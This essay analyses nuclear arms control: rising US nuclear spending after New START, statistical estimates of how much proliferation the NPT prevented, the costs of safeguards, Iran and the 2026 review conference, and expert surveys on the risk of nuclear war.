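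American nuclear spending has gone up. The Pentagon requested $71.4 billion for nuclear forces in fiscal year 2027, 15% more than the $62 billion it requested a year earlier (Liang, *Costs Soar in $1.45 Trillion Defense Request*, 2026). Energy Department funding for warhead work would rise from $24.2 billion to $27.4 billion (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *FY 2027 Defense Budget Request Briefing Book Fact Sheet*, 2026).

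These increases should not be attributed to the loss of the treaty. Liang attributes the Pentagon's increase to programmes that were planned long before and are now entering full production. The largest is the Columbia submarine, which would get $16.1 billion, up from $9.6 billion. In July the Navy awarded $76.6 billion in contracts for five Columbias and nine attack submarines (Ceder, 2026, *Navy awards $76.6 billion for Virginia, Columbia-class submarines*). The five Columbias are among the 12 it had always intended to buy. Spending was also climbing fast while New START was still in force. The request for $62 billion was itself a sharp increase (Liang, 2025, *Trump Administration Increases Nuclear Weapons Budget*). A campaign group's figures show that spending by all nine nuclear-armed states rose by 19% in 2025 to $119 billion (The Straits Times, 2026, *US leads record rise in spending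 on nuclear arsenals, campaign group says*).

So far, events look most like the CBO's first scenario, in which the United States keeps to its existing plans at no extra cost. To comply with New START, the Navy had disabled four of the 24 missile tubes on each of its 14 Ohio-class submarines. Reopening them would be an obvious early step in an expansion, but only 20 tubes per boat were operational in October 2026, according to Howard's *Fewer Boomers. Fewer Tubes. More Adversaries* (2026). A new Pentagon strategy may also weaken the case for expansion. *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that the strategy puts more emphasis on short-range nuclear weapons and less on being able to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces, a task that has historically driven demand for more strategic warheads.

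The cheapest form of expansion would be hard to detect, however, because loading existing missiles up to the START II level would cost the Pentagon only about $100 million, just over a thousandth of its nuclear request for one year. Russia's forces are even harder to assess from outside, because inspections and data exchanges had stopped before New START expired. Russia's offers to keep the limits suggest that it would prefer to avoid an arms race, but they don't indicate how many warheads its missiles carry.

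American officials have discussed three purchases that could mark the start of a costlier path, and only one of them would clearly have broken New START's limits:

- The Navy may buy three more Columbias, at an average of about $12 billion each on current estimates. A fleet of 15 would have 240 missile tubes, still fewer than the 280 that the Navy kept in use under the treaty.
- The Air Force intends to buy more of its new nuclear cruise missiles, whose expected lifetime purchase cost has risen from $9.8 billion to $11.8 billion in two years. New START counted each bomber as one warhead however many missiles it carried, so it would have allowed these too.
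- The American commander in the Pacific wants 200 B-21 bombers, while the Air Force plans to buy 100. Alongside the 400 land-based missiles the country now deploys and the 192 planned for 12 Columbias, 200 nuclear-armed bombers would bring the total to 792, well over the treaty's limit of 700.

Even the cost of the bombers would be hard to attribute to the treaty's end. The B-21 also carries conventional weapons, and the case for a larger arsenal now rests heavily on China, which New START never covered. Williams (2026), who runs the warhead agency, told Congress in April that the United States faced two near-peer nuclear adversaries for the first time. If China's build-up would have led the United States to abandon the limits anyway, an analyst should attribute the extra cost to the build-up.

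## How much nuclear proliferation the Non-Proliferation Treaty prevented

Governments wrote the NPT to limit the number of nuclear-armed countries, so the natural way to measure its effect is to count the countries that would otherwise have built the bomb. The popular estimate subtracts today's number of nuclear-armed countries from a 1963 forecast. In March of that year, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy told a news conference that 15, 20 or 25 might have them in the 1970s. Nine have them today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea. By this estimate, the treaty kept 6 to 16 countries from becoming nuclear states. The Arms Control Association's *THE NPT AT 50* lists the lower-than-predicted number of nuclear states among the treaty's accomplishments.

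### A warning used as a baseline

Kennedy was describing a possibility he wanted to prevent, and a frightening number helped his case for the nuclear test ban he was seeking that spring. According to New Paradigms Forum's *Evaluating the NPT*, most observers in 1961 expected the number of nuclear states to soar. But many of these forecasts started from a list of countries that would soon be able to build a bomb, and ability turned out to be a poor guide, since dozens of countries could build one today and have not.

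The timing doesn't fit the popular argument very well either. West Germany, Italy and Japan, rich countries that forecasters had worried about, signed the treaty early but ratified it only in 1975 and 1976, and none of them built a bomb in the meantime.

Several other things held countries back. The United States had promised to defend all three of these countries, which gave them less need for nuclear weapons of their own. It also put heavy pressure on allies that tried to build them anyway, notably South Korea and Taiwan. Nicholas Miller argued in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that the threat of American sanctions stopped many countries from starting a weapons program. In his view, sanctions look ineffective because the governments that end up under them had the least to lose.

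Export controls made it harder to build nuclear weapons. India's 1974 test used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied with little more than a promise that it would be used peacefully. In 1975 seven supplier countries began to coordinate their rules, and by 1977 they had agreed on a list of controlled exports. A weapons programme was also expensive, and most countries had no enemy that would have justified the expense.

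These causes are hard to separate from the treaty. American diplomats could press South Korea to ratify the NPT, which it did in 1975, and then hold it to a legal promise. Supplier countries could ask buyers to accept inspections that the treaty had made normal. The treaty's estimated effect is small if an analyst assumes that the alliances, sanctions and export controls would have been just as strong without it, and larger if the analyst assumes they would have been weaker. The subtraction from Kennedy's number doesn't distinguish between these two cases.

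Some of the best-known successes happened largely outside the treaty. Argentina and Brazil, two rivals with ambitious nuclear programmes, agreed to inspect each other in 1991. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. South Africa dismantled its own bombs shortly before it joined in 1991. In these cases, joining the treaty mostly confirmed decisions the governments had already made, although the prospect of being accepted as a normal member may have influenced South Africa.

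### How selection can imitate an effect

Comparing members with non-members does not rely on Kennedy's forecast, but it introduces the selection effect. Suppose there are 120 countries without nuclear weapons. A hundred have almost no interest in getting them, and only 1% of that group would start a weapons programme in the next 30 years. The other 20 are seriously interested, and half would start one. All of the uninterested countries join a treaty, along with ten of the interested ones.

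| | Members that start a programme | Non-members that start one | Apparent reduction | Programmes really prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty has no effect | 6 of 110 (5.5%) | 5 of 10 (50%) | 89% | 0 |
| Treaty halves the chance for interested members | 3.5 of 110 (3.2%) | 5 of 10 (50%) | 94% | 2.5 |

A treaty that has no effect appears to cut the risk of proliferation by 89%, and one that prevents two or three weapons programmes appears only slightly more effective. Comparing members interested in nuclear weapons with non-members that are also interested gives the correct answers, 0% and 50%. This comparison is difficult because governments that want nuclear weapons tend to hide it.

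### Fuhrmann and Lupu's estimate

The most careful attempt at such a comparison is *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016) by the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu. Their data cover 1970 to 2000, with one observation for each country in each year, such as Pakistan in 1985.

They first needed to measure how willing each state was to commit to the NPT, separately from whether it had joined. Lupu had developed a method for this in earlier work on other treaties. Political scientists place American legislators on a scale based on their votes, because members who vote alike probably want similar things. Lupu placed countries on a similar scale by treating each treaty ratification as a vote. A country's position on the scale helps predict how likely it was to ratify the NPT.

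They next paired observations that looked alike in the model, one from a member and one from a non-member. A country that ratifies few treaties and has a dangerous rival, for example, should be paired with a similar country. Finally, they ran a regression on the matched sample to estimate how membership changed a country's chance of pursuing nuclear weapons and its chance of acquiring them. Membership significantly reduced both.

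*Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports that non-members had a 6.65% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14% for members. Danny Bressler wrote the essay for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

absolute risk reduction = 6.65 – 1.14 = 5.51 percentage points a year

relative risk reduction = 5.51 / 6.65 = 83%

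These look like the chances that a country was pursuing weapons in a given year, not that it started pursuing them that year. If each of 150 members had a 1.14% chance of starting a programme every year, they would have started about 50 in three decades, but only a handful are known.

The result for acquisition deserves less weight because few countries acquired nuclear weapons between 1970 and 2000. India, Pakistan and South Africa did, and some datasets date Israel's arsenal to the early 1970s. All four were outside the treaty at the time. The period also excludes the treaty's worst failure, North Korea's withdrawal in 2003 and nuclear test in 2006.

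### From a percentage to a number of countries

The 83% reduction does not show how many nuclear states the treaty prevented, and rough estimates vary widely depending on how many countries the reduction applied to. The NPT has about 185 members without nuclear weapons. If the reduction of 5.51 percentage points applied to all of them, about ten more countries would have been pursuing weapons at any time without the treaty. If it applied only to, say, 40 countries with the industry to build a bomb, the number would be about two.

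Suppose also that a programme lasts 15 years on average and that two-thirds succeed. (Of six prominent holdouts, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa built weapons, while Argentina and Brazil didn't.) Over the 31 years of the study:

all members: 10.2 × 31 / 15 × 2/3 = about 14 nuclear states prevented

capable members only: 2.2 × 31 / 15 × 2/3 = about 3

The first answer happens to fall within Kennedy's range, but it assumes that countries like Malta and Fiji could plausibly have become nuclear powers. The second is more believable. Both answers attribute the entire 83% to the treaty. Even if that is correct, they are somewhat too high, because many countries joined the treaty late in the period.

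### The other studies

Fuhrmann and Lupu also tabulated 13 quantitative studies of the treaty and proliferation. Six found that membership was associated with less proliferation. The other seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

This split is weaker evidence against the treaty than it may seem. There have been so few weapons programmes that a study can easily miss a real effect, so "no significant relationship" often means only that there was too little data to tell. The six favourable studies also deserve caution, because the selection effect would produce a simple correlation even if the treaty had no effect.

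The studies also all rely on uncertain data. Governments keep nuclear weapons programmes secret, so researchers disagree about which countries had one and when. There are so few cases that changing a few dates can change a finding. Fuhrmann and Lupu's matching does not address this problem, because an undiscovered programme is still counted as abstention. Such mistakes probably make the treaty look more effective than it was, because members have an extra reason to hide their programmes.

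Membership is a crude measure. Sauerteig (2019), in *The Effectiveness of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime*, separated the system into what states promise, how inspectors verify it and how other states respond to violations. A membership variable captures only the promise, so Iraq in 1985, where inspectors were missing a great deal, counts the same as any well-monitored member.

### Whether statistics can answer the question

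Bressler doubts that the treaty's effect on proliferation can be measured. He calls the question "fundamentally unidentified," a term the econometricians Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke use for questions that no amount of the available kind of data could answer. Measuring the effect properly would require rerunning history without the treaty or assigning membership to countries at random.

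Countries join the treaty for different reasons. Some never wanted nuclear weapons, so they gave up nothing by joining. Others wanted them but joined reluctantly because of pressure from allies or the offer of civil nuclear technology, and then found a secret programme too risky. In a third group, a government joined sincerely and a later one regretted it, but leaving would have revealed its intentions. The treaty restrains only the last two groups, yet all three appear in the data as members without weapons. Asking governments which group they belong to would not help, because one that wants the bomb has every reason to deny it.

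Matching solves the problem only as far as the model captures what governments want. Fuhrmann and Lupu acknowledged that their measure was imperfect and tested how large an unmeasured influence would have to be to reverse the finding. Bressler reports that it would have to be quite large, so he calls their results strong evidence, if one accepts that the hidden differences are limited.

A hypothetical case shows how large "quite large" might be. Suppose that countries secretly determined to get the bomb pursue it in half of all years, and other countries in 0.5% of years, regardless of which treaties they have joined. If the treaty had no effect, about 12% of the matched non-member observations would have to come from determined countries, compared with 1.3% of the member ones, to produce Fuhrmann and Lupu's figures. That is a big imbalance to remain after matching, but it isn't absurd, because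 a general habit of ratifying treaties is a poor guide to how badly Pakistan wanted a bomb after India's test, although the measures of rivalry should capture some of that. With a smaller imbalance, the treaty would have a real effect, but 83% would still considerably overestimate it.

An instrumental variable, which Bressler mentions as a possibility, might give a better estimate. It would have to be something that pushed countries into the treaty for reasons unrelated to their interest in weapons, and no one has found a convincing one. The large membership drive before the treaty's extension in 1995 is a weak candidate, because the last countries to join were mostly ones that couldn't build a bomb or ones, like Brazil, that had already given up pursuing one.

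### What the individual cases add

Historical cases, unlike regressions, can show how the treaty restrained a government. Inspection is the mechanism with the best evidence. Members without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards, which are checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that they are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Bressler (2021), in *Has the nuclear nonproliferation treaty limited the spread of nuclear weapons?*, argues that safeguards made proliferation "harder to do and easier to stop", even if nobody can say by how much.

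Five members are known or widely believed to have broken the treaty's rules: Iraq, Libya, Syria, Iran and North Korea. Inspectors have a mixed record in these cases.

- In North Korea, they found in 1992 that the country's account of its plutonium didn't add up. This started the crisis that led to a freeze on its main reactor in 1994.
- In Iran, they described a large undeclared programme in a series of reports from 2003, after an opposition group had exposed two of the sites.
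- In Iraq, they missed a secret programme, parts of which were next to buildings they inspected. After the 1991 Gulf War, experts concluded that Iraq might have been less than a year from a test.
- In Syria, they largely missed a reactor that Israel bombed in 2007.
- In Libya, the government gave up its programme in 2003 under outside pressure, and inspectors then verified that it had done so.

The failure in Iraq led to a much better inspection system. Inspectors had mainly checked the material that governments declared, but from the early 1990s the IAEA also looked for undeclared material. In 1997 it approved the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access. More than 130 countries had concluded one by 2021. An estimate based on 1970–2000 therefore mostly measures the treaty's effect under weaker inspections than those that followed.

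Sceptics reply that information alone stops no state from seeking nuclear weapons. The treaty has no means of enforcement, so other states have to supply sanctions or force. Petrovics (2021) notes in *The Right Tool for the Job* that some of these efforts halted or reversed a weapons programme, while many others backfired. In one much-debated case, Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. The strike destroyed a reactor that was under IAEA safeguards, and many historians think it persuaded Saddam Hussein to put far more money into a secret weapons programme.

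The sceptics are right to question how much credit the treaty deserves, but their argument doesn't show that it had no effect. China's first test in 1964, before the treaty existed, surprised both superpowers. Since 1970 no member has produced nuclear weapons while safeguards were operating, and North Korea had to expel the inspectors and leave the treaty. Some governments must have considered a secret programme and decided that they would probably be caught. Such decisions leave little trace, so case studies too tend to overlook deterrence.

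The treaty could also have increased proliferation in some places, because it promises members access to peaceful nuclear technology. Fuhrmann's earlier research found that countries that received civil nuclear assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes. Trained engineers and research reactors are useful for both civil and weapons programmes. A full assessment would subtract this effect from the benefits of inspection. However, suppliers sold reactors before the NPT and would have sold them without it, probably with weaker conditions.

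Based on the statistics and the cases together, the treaty seems likely to have prevented or long delayed a few nuclear arsenals, perhaps one to four. There is fairly good evidence that it had some effect, but any particular number is poorly supported.

### No estimate in lives or money

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of what the NPT is worth in lives or money, although there are many such estimates for the Montreal Protocol. An estimate would have to multiply the number of nuclear states prevented by the change in the risk of war that each would have caused, then by the number of deaths in such a war. The first number is uncertain by a factor of several, and scholars disagree about whether additional nuclear states would have raised the risk of war at all.

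The money saved on weapons would be easier to estimate. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, an advocacy group, put Pakistan's and Israel's nuclear spending at a little over $1 billion each in 2024. If the treaty prevented three arsenals of that size, it saves the countries that would have built them about $3 billion a year. This is a real saving only if the weapons would have been worth less to those countries than they cost, and a government willing to pay for a bomb would presumably think it was worth the money.

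### What the treaty costs

The visible cost is small. The IAEA spent roughly €150 million a year from its regular budget on safeguards in the early 2020s, and governments added some voluntary contributions. The money paid for about 3,000 inspections and other visits a year. Inspectors go where the nuclear material is, so they do much of their work in countries such as Japan and Canada, which have big civil nuclear industries but which few people suspect of wanting a bomb.

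Part of this spending would exist without the treaty. The IAEA dates from 1957, and suppliers were asking for inspections of individual reactors before 1970. But the agency's accounts omit what members spend. Operators have to measure and record their nuclear material, host inspectors and sometimes stop work while they check seals and cameras. No reliable total seems to exist for these costs. They fall mostly on countries without nuclear weapons, because the five recognised nuclear powers voluntarily open only selected civil sites to inspection.

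A break-even calculation shows how little the treaty would have to achieve to cover the IAEA's costs. Suppose that safeguards cost $170 million a year, that a single nuclear attack on a city would kill 100,000 people and that the value of a statistical life is $5 million:

$170 million / (100,000 × $5 million) = 0.00034, or about 1 in 3,000

Safeguards pay for themselves if they lower the yearly chance of such an attack by 0.034 percentage points, or 0.0034 points for a war that killed a million people. These reductions are small, but concluding that safeguards achieve them requires some confidence that fewer nuclear states means less risk. The calculation does not estimate the treaty's actual value.

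Enforcement can cost far more than inspection. Sanctions on Iraq and Iran did great harm to ordinary people, and the United States justified its 2003 invasion of Iraq partly by citing a nuclear programme that no longer existed. UN inspectors had reported before the invasion that they had found no evidence of one. Not all of this harm should be attributed to the treaty, since the United States might have gone to war anyway. But an analyst who credits the NPT with stopping programmes that were ended by sanctions or bombing should also count some of the damage those measures did. The treaty's costs could then easily be hundreds of times the safeguards budget.

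### North Korea, Iran and the 2026 conference

The treaty's future value depends on whether it lasts. Its members' review conference ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, for the third time in a row. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), an important obstacle was a sentence saying that Iran can never seek or acquire nuclear weapons. The American delegation insisted on it. Iran refused, and also objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, called the outcome "disastrous for this regime".

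Others were calmer about the missing document. The Russian news agency RIA Novosti reported that Russia's foreign ministry did not see it as a tragedy. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, pointed out that a single regional dispute had blocked agreement each time, over a proposed zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East in 2015 and over Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant in 2022. *Is the NPT unraveling?*, a statistical analysis of the statements countries make at these conferences, found little evidence that nuclear and non-nuclear states were drifting further apart.

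Failed conferences have been a poor predictor of the treaty's collapse, which experts have forecast for about as long as the treaty has existed. The 1980 conference ended in discord, and two years later American intelligence judged the whole system to be in trouble. The 1990 conference also failed to agree on a text, yet within a few years France, China, South Africa and three former Soviet republics that had held Soviet weapons joined the treaty, and members extended it indefinitely.

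Iran is a more serious test of the treaty than a missing document. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, and the sites were attacked again in the war that began on 28 February 2026. Inspectors have had no access to the bombed sites since the first attacks. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) reports that the IAEA cannot verify what has happened to 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade and enough for up to ten bombs. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that the agency's head was still urging Iran to let inspectors in immediately at a Security Council meeting in October.

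The IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 on 9 September to report Iran to the Security Council. It had found Iran in breach of its obligations in June 2025. (The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) dates this finding to June 2026, but delegates at the review conference were already arguing over it in May.) The last such referral, in 2006, led to a series of UN sanctions. This time Russia and China voted against the resolution and can veto any response. So the treaty's main strengths, inspection and the collective reaction to what inspectors find, are much weaker than they were 20 years ago.

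Iranian politicians are also threatening to withdraw Iran from the treaty. Members of parliament submitted a withdrawal bill in September, according to *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026) by the Iranian state outlet PressTV. The Russian magazine Profil reported that several such bills were registered by 23 November, and that the lawmaker Ebrahim Azizi said there was a will to pass them. The treaty lets a country leave with three months' notice. Similar threats have not led to withdrawal before, and President Masoud Pezeshkian said in September that Iran would accept inspections as part of a wider diplomatic agreement.

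North Korea is the only country that has announced its withdrawal from the treaty. Its neighbours South Korea and Japan are still members, so one withdrawal doesn't automatically lead to others. A second withdrawal might have more effect, particularly after the bombing of safeguarded sites. Other governments could conclude that membership gives them little protection, or that having a half-finished nuclear programme is the most dangerous position.

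Even if Iran left the treaty and built a bomb, the treaty might still have delayed it. North Korea joined in 1985 and tested its first weapon 21 years later, and Iran's enrichment programme has been public knowledge since 2002. Sanctions, sabotage and Iran's own hesitation also contributed to the delay in Iran's case. An assessment that counts only the countries with nuclear weapons at the end of the period studied gives no value to such delays.

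## Whether arms control lowered the probability of nuclear war

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, so analysts cannot compare how often nuclear war occurred before and after a treaty. Going 81 years without nuclear war is compatible with very different levels of risk. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% every year, the world would have had a 44% chance of getting through all 81 years without one (0.99 to the power 81).

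| Yearly chance of nuclear war | Chance of 81 peaceful years |
|---|---|
| 5% | 2% |
| 1% | 44% |
| 0.5% | 67% |
| 0.1% | 92% |

The record of years without nuclear war is strong evidence against a yearly risk of 5%, but it is only 1.5 times as likely under a yearly risk of 0.5% as under one of 1%. Someone who began by thinking those two rates equally likely should now put 60% on the lower one. Raising that ratio to 20 to 1 would take a record of almost 600 years.

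It is even harder to test whether a treaty lowered the risk. Suppose the risk of nuclear war was 1% a year until 1972, and the treaties that began with SALT then halved it. The chance of avoiding nuclear war from 1945 to 2026 would be 58%, compared with 44% if the treaties had done nothing. But if the risk had been 0.5% a year all along and the treaties had done nothing, the chance would be 67%. The absence of nuclear war therefore fits this last case slightly better than the case in which the treaties halved the risk.

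Close calls would provide more data if analysts could agree on what to count. Williams, Karger and colleagues collected six lists of them in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024). The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, found 24 incidents between 1956 and 2016, or one every two and a half years. The French analyst Bruno Tertrais counted only cases in which leaders very seriously considered using nuclear weapons, and found three between 1945 and 2017. If the risk of war was 1% a year, then on average one in 40 of the institute's incidents would end in war, or about one in four of Tertrais's, but nobody knows the true fraction for either list. Governments also release their files late, so a drop in close calls after a treaty might only mean that the newer ones are still secret.

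Even the one war in which a country used nuclear weapons is a poor guide to the probability of nuclear war. Kwong, Bartoux and Acton (2025), in *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks*, point out that Japan did not know in 1945 that the bomb existed, so the United States could not have forced a surrender by threatening to use it.

### How treaties could lower the risk, or raise it

The classic argument for arms control is that it can reduce the temptation to strike first. Suppose two countries each have 100 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be sure of destroying one silo. If each missile carries ten warheads, 20 missiles can destroy all 100 of the enemy's. In a crisis, both governments then have reason to fire before they lose their forces. If each missile carries only one warhead, the attacker would need 200 missiles but has only 100. A treaty that limits warheads per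 missile, as START II would have done for land-based missiles, therefore removes much of the temptation. Supporters of the ABM Treaty similarly argued that a defence too weak to stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles that survived a first strike, which would make striking first look safer.

A second argument, made by the Council on Foreign Relations, is that good agreements make each side's forces more predictable and help both avoid dangerous build-ups. One expert surveyed by Williams and colleagues doubted that limits on weapons reduce risk at all, but thought the accompanying inspections keep the American-Russian relationship fairly stable.

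Treaties may also keep governments talking. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. RAND's *New START's Expiration Will Make the World Less Safe* (2026) says that Russia may load more warheads onto its existing missiles, but that the political effects of one agreement collapsing after another may be the greater danger.

American critics in the 1970s and 1980s argued that treaties could raise the risk of nuclear war by "lulling" the public into false confidence while the other side cheated or kept building weapons. The Senate debate on SALT II is evidence against this argument, because it ended with demands for more defence spending. A country could still become complacent about a danger that a treaty only appears to cover, but that would be hard to detect in its defence budget.

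Treaties might also push competition into weapons they leave out. SALT capped launchers, and both sides went on adding warheads to each missile, which makes a first strike more tempting. The United States had already begun doing so in 1970, so SALT permitted this growth rather than starting it. A newer example is the hypersonic glider, which launches on a rocket and then manoeuvres towards its target. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Formal risk assessments and nuclear arms control*, some intercontinental gliders would have escaped New START's limits because they don't follow a ballistic path for at least half their range. Ibrahim (2026), in *From Treaty to Uncertainty*, calls treaties "products of their moment" and notes how little the world of 2026 resembles that of 2010. That change is a good reason to expect gaps in New START's coverage, but it isn't evidence that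 the treaty created the competition in weapons it didn't cover.

Others think the treaties made little difference. Bell, a sceptic interviewed for *Russia-US nuclear pact is about to end and we won't see another*, accepts that START and New START may have saved some money and gave the two governments a useful forum. But he doubts they fundamentally changed the probability of war, which he thinks depends mostly on the fear of mutual destruction.

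### The largest survey of expert opinion

Since the historical record can't settle the argument, researchers have asked people to estimate probabilities. Williams and colleagues ran the largest survey of nuclear experts so far, for the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network. Between March and August 2024 they questioned 110 experts, most of whom had worked on nuclear policy for at least five years, and 41 "superforecasters", people whose predictions in earlier tournaments had been very accurate. The median participant spent nine hours on the two questionnaires.

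The main question was how likely it is that nuclear weapons will kill more than 10 million people, within a five-year period, by 2045. The median expert said 5%, the median superforecaster said 1%, and a sample of 401 members of the American public gave 10%. The experts' figure is roughly 0.25% a year and the superforecasters' roughly 0.05%. The past is weak evidence about which group is right, because 81 years without such a war is likely at either rate (82% at the experts' and 96% at the superforecasters').

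The experts also disagreed a great deal among themselves. The middle half of their answers ran from 1% to 18.5%.

Participants then estimated how much each of six policies would reduce the risk. The researchers told them to consider only each policy's own effects and to ignore what its adoption would reveal about relations between governments.

| Policy | Median reduction, experts | Median reduction, superforecasters | Closest past agreement |
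|---|---|---|---|
| Secure crisis communications network for leaders of all nuclear-armed states | 25% | 15% | 1963 hotline |
| "Failsafe" reviews by all nuclear-armed states of how an accidental or mistaken launch could happen | 20% | 10% | None |
| Joint assessment of AI in nuclear command systems, with a moratorium on high-risk uses, by the five recognised nuclear powers | 20% | 7% | None |
| Ratification of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty by all nuclear-armed states | 10% | 5% | 1963 ban on tests in the air, in space and under water |
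| End of the US president's sole authority to order a nuclear attack | 10% | 3% | None (a domestic rule) |
| Treaty to stop production of material for weapons, signed by the five powers, India and Pakistan | 9% | 3% | Loosely, the safeguards under the NPT |
| **All six together** | **50%** | **42%** | |

None of the six policies would limit missiles, bombers or warheads, whereas every treaty from SALT to New START did. The highest-scoring policy is an improved hotline network, and the two formal treaties score near the bottom. Participants who favoured the network often cited the Cuban missile crisis. Doubters replied that some governments don't answer their existing hotlines, or might use a new one to spread false information.

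The totals are a reason not to read these numbers too exactly. If the six effects were independent, the experts' medians would combine to a reduction of about 65%, so their estimate of 50% for the whole package implies that the policies overlap. The superforecasters' medians would combine to 36%, but they estimated 42% for the whole package. Medians don't have to combine neatly, but it's odd that one group's package estimate was below its combined figure and the other's was above.

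### From percentages to deaths

With the experts' medians, the expected number of deaths that the communications network would avoid by 2045 is

5% × 25% × 10 million = 125,000

This is a minimum for those inputs, because the question was about wars that kill more than 10 million. The superforecasters' medians give 15,000.

Multiplying medians can mislead, however, because the people who see the most danger aren't necessarily those who expect the policy to help most. Williams and colleagues also calculated the absolute reduction for each participant. The median was 0.85 percentage points among experts (85,000 deaths) and 0.1 points among superforecasters (10,000 deaths). For the middle half of the experts, the reduction ranged from 0.02 to 4.4 points, or 2,000 to 440,000 deaths.

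The survey's answers also allow a rough estimate of cost per death avoided. The median expert thought that giving a non-profit group $500 million would raise the chance of getting the network from 15% to 25%. Ten percent of 85,000 deaths is 8,500, so the grant would cost about $59,000 per expected death avoided. The superforecasters' numbers give about $625,000. Both are far below the $5 million value of a statistical life used earlier. Williams and colleagues caution against using their results to estimate cost-effectiveness, because unlikely wars that kill far more than 10 million people probably account for much of the benefit. More fundamentally, these inputs are all opinions about policies nobody has tried, so they don't measure the effect of any past treaty.

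### Forecasts for treaties like New START and the INF Treaty

Smaller groups in the same survey judged two policies that closely resemble past treaties. For a successor to New START, the median estimated reduction in risk was 20% among 25 experts and 5% among 11 superforecasters. For new limits or bans on intermediate-range missiles, like those in the INF Treaty, it was 20% among 23 experts and 9% among 17 superforecasters. The median absolute reductions for the New START successor were 0.75 and 0.04 percentage points, or 75,000 and 4,000 fewer expected deaths. At $5 million per death, before discounting, the treaty would be worth $375 billion by the experts' median estimate and $20 billion by the superforecasters'.

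Experts who expected a successor to New START to help cited inspections, regular contact and the prevention of an arms race. Those who expected little benefit pointed out that 1,500 warheads are more than enough for a catastrophe. Some thought that a war between India and Pakistan, or between the United States and China, was more likely to kill 10 million people. Another objection was that no treaty would stop a government from using its weapons once a war was going badly.

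Inconsistent answers to the two questionnaires suggest that participants found it hard to isolate the treaty's own effect. In the first, they estimated how the risk would change if Russia and the United States or NATO signed any agreement limiting nuclear forces, and they could count the agreement as a sign of better relations. That should make the reduction larger than in the second questionnaire, which excluded such signs. But the experts' median reduction was 20% both times, and the superforecasters' was zero in the first and 5% in the second. The agreements and the groups differed somewhat, which may explain part of the inconsistency.

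Neither group thought the number of warheads mattered very much. If the world total rose above 15,000, from about 12,500 in 2023, the median participant in each group would raise their estimate of the risk by about 10%. If fighting between Russia and the United States killed 500 people, that estimate would roughly triple. By these estimates, a treaty that helped prevent such a clash would do far more to reduce the risk than one that only trimmed the arsenals.

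The survey also estimates how much another nuclear-armed state would add to the danger, a figure missing from valuations of the NPT. Experts thought that a new nuclear state other than Iran would raise the risk by 30%, and superforecasters said 20%. Given each group's starting probability, these increases amount to 150,000 expected deaths by 2045 for each additional state according to the experts, and 20,000 according to the superforecasters. The estimates partly reflect the dangerous conditions that would lead a country to build a bomb, so they overstate what preventing the arsenal alone would achieve.

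The sample is also a weakness. Williams and colleagues recruited few people from Russia, China or the Koreas, offered the survey only in English, and acknowledged that their policies leaned "dovish". Experts with longer careers expected less from the policies. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions that resolved within about six months, so their record is limited evidence of how accurate their forecasts to 2045 are.

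### Earlier surveys

Williams and colleagues list several older surveys, with very different questions.

| Survey | Participants | Event | Median | Rough yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philip Tetlock's, 1997 | 11 nuclear experts | Nuclear weapons used in war by 2047 | 29% | 0.7% |
| Lugar Survey, 2005 | 79 security experts | Nuclear attack within 10 years | 20% | 2.2% |
| PS21, 2015 | 50 security experts | Nuclear war deadlier than the Second World War | 5% or 6.8% | 0.2–0.5% |
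| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | 12 nuclear experts | Nuclear weapons kill a tenth of humanity by 2050 | 3.4% | 0.12% |
| Same tournament | 88 superforecasters | Same | 1.8% | 0.06% |

(Williams and colleagues give two versions of the PS21 result, with periods of 25 and 15 years.)

The yearly rates mostly fall as the event gets worse, as they should. They can't show whether the risk fell while START was in force or rose as treaties ended, because nobody asked comparable experts the same question in both periods. Later events can't settle much either. The ten years covered by the Lugar Survey passed without a nuclear attack, but the survey's median estimate implied an 80% chance of that.

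### How far apart forecasters can be

In a narrower study, Kwong and colleagues brought 36 experts to three workshops in 2024 on possible crises between the United States and North Korea, Russia and China. Participants in each workshop considered four scenarios that began with 25 deaths. They estimated the chance of escalation through five further steps: another 100 deaths, a nuclear alert by the adversary, nuclear use by the adversary in the region, nuclear use by the United States, and a nuclear attack on a US state.

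For one of the Chinese scenarios, participants' estimates of the probability of all-out nuclear war differed by 20 orders of magnitude. If the crisis were replayed once a second, one participant's estimate implied that such a war would occur after 11 seconds on average, and another's implied that it would take more than 2,000 times the age of the universe. Expertise did not explain the differences. In March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records had also disagreed by seven orders of magnitude about the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon in London during the next month.

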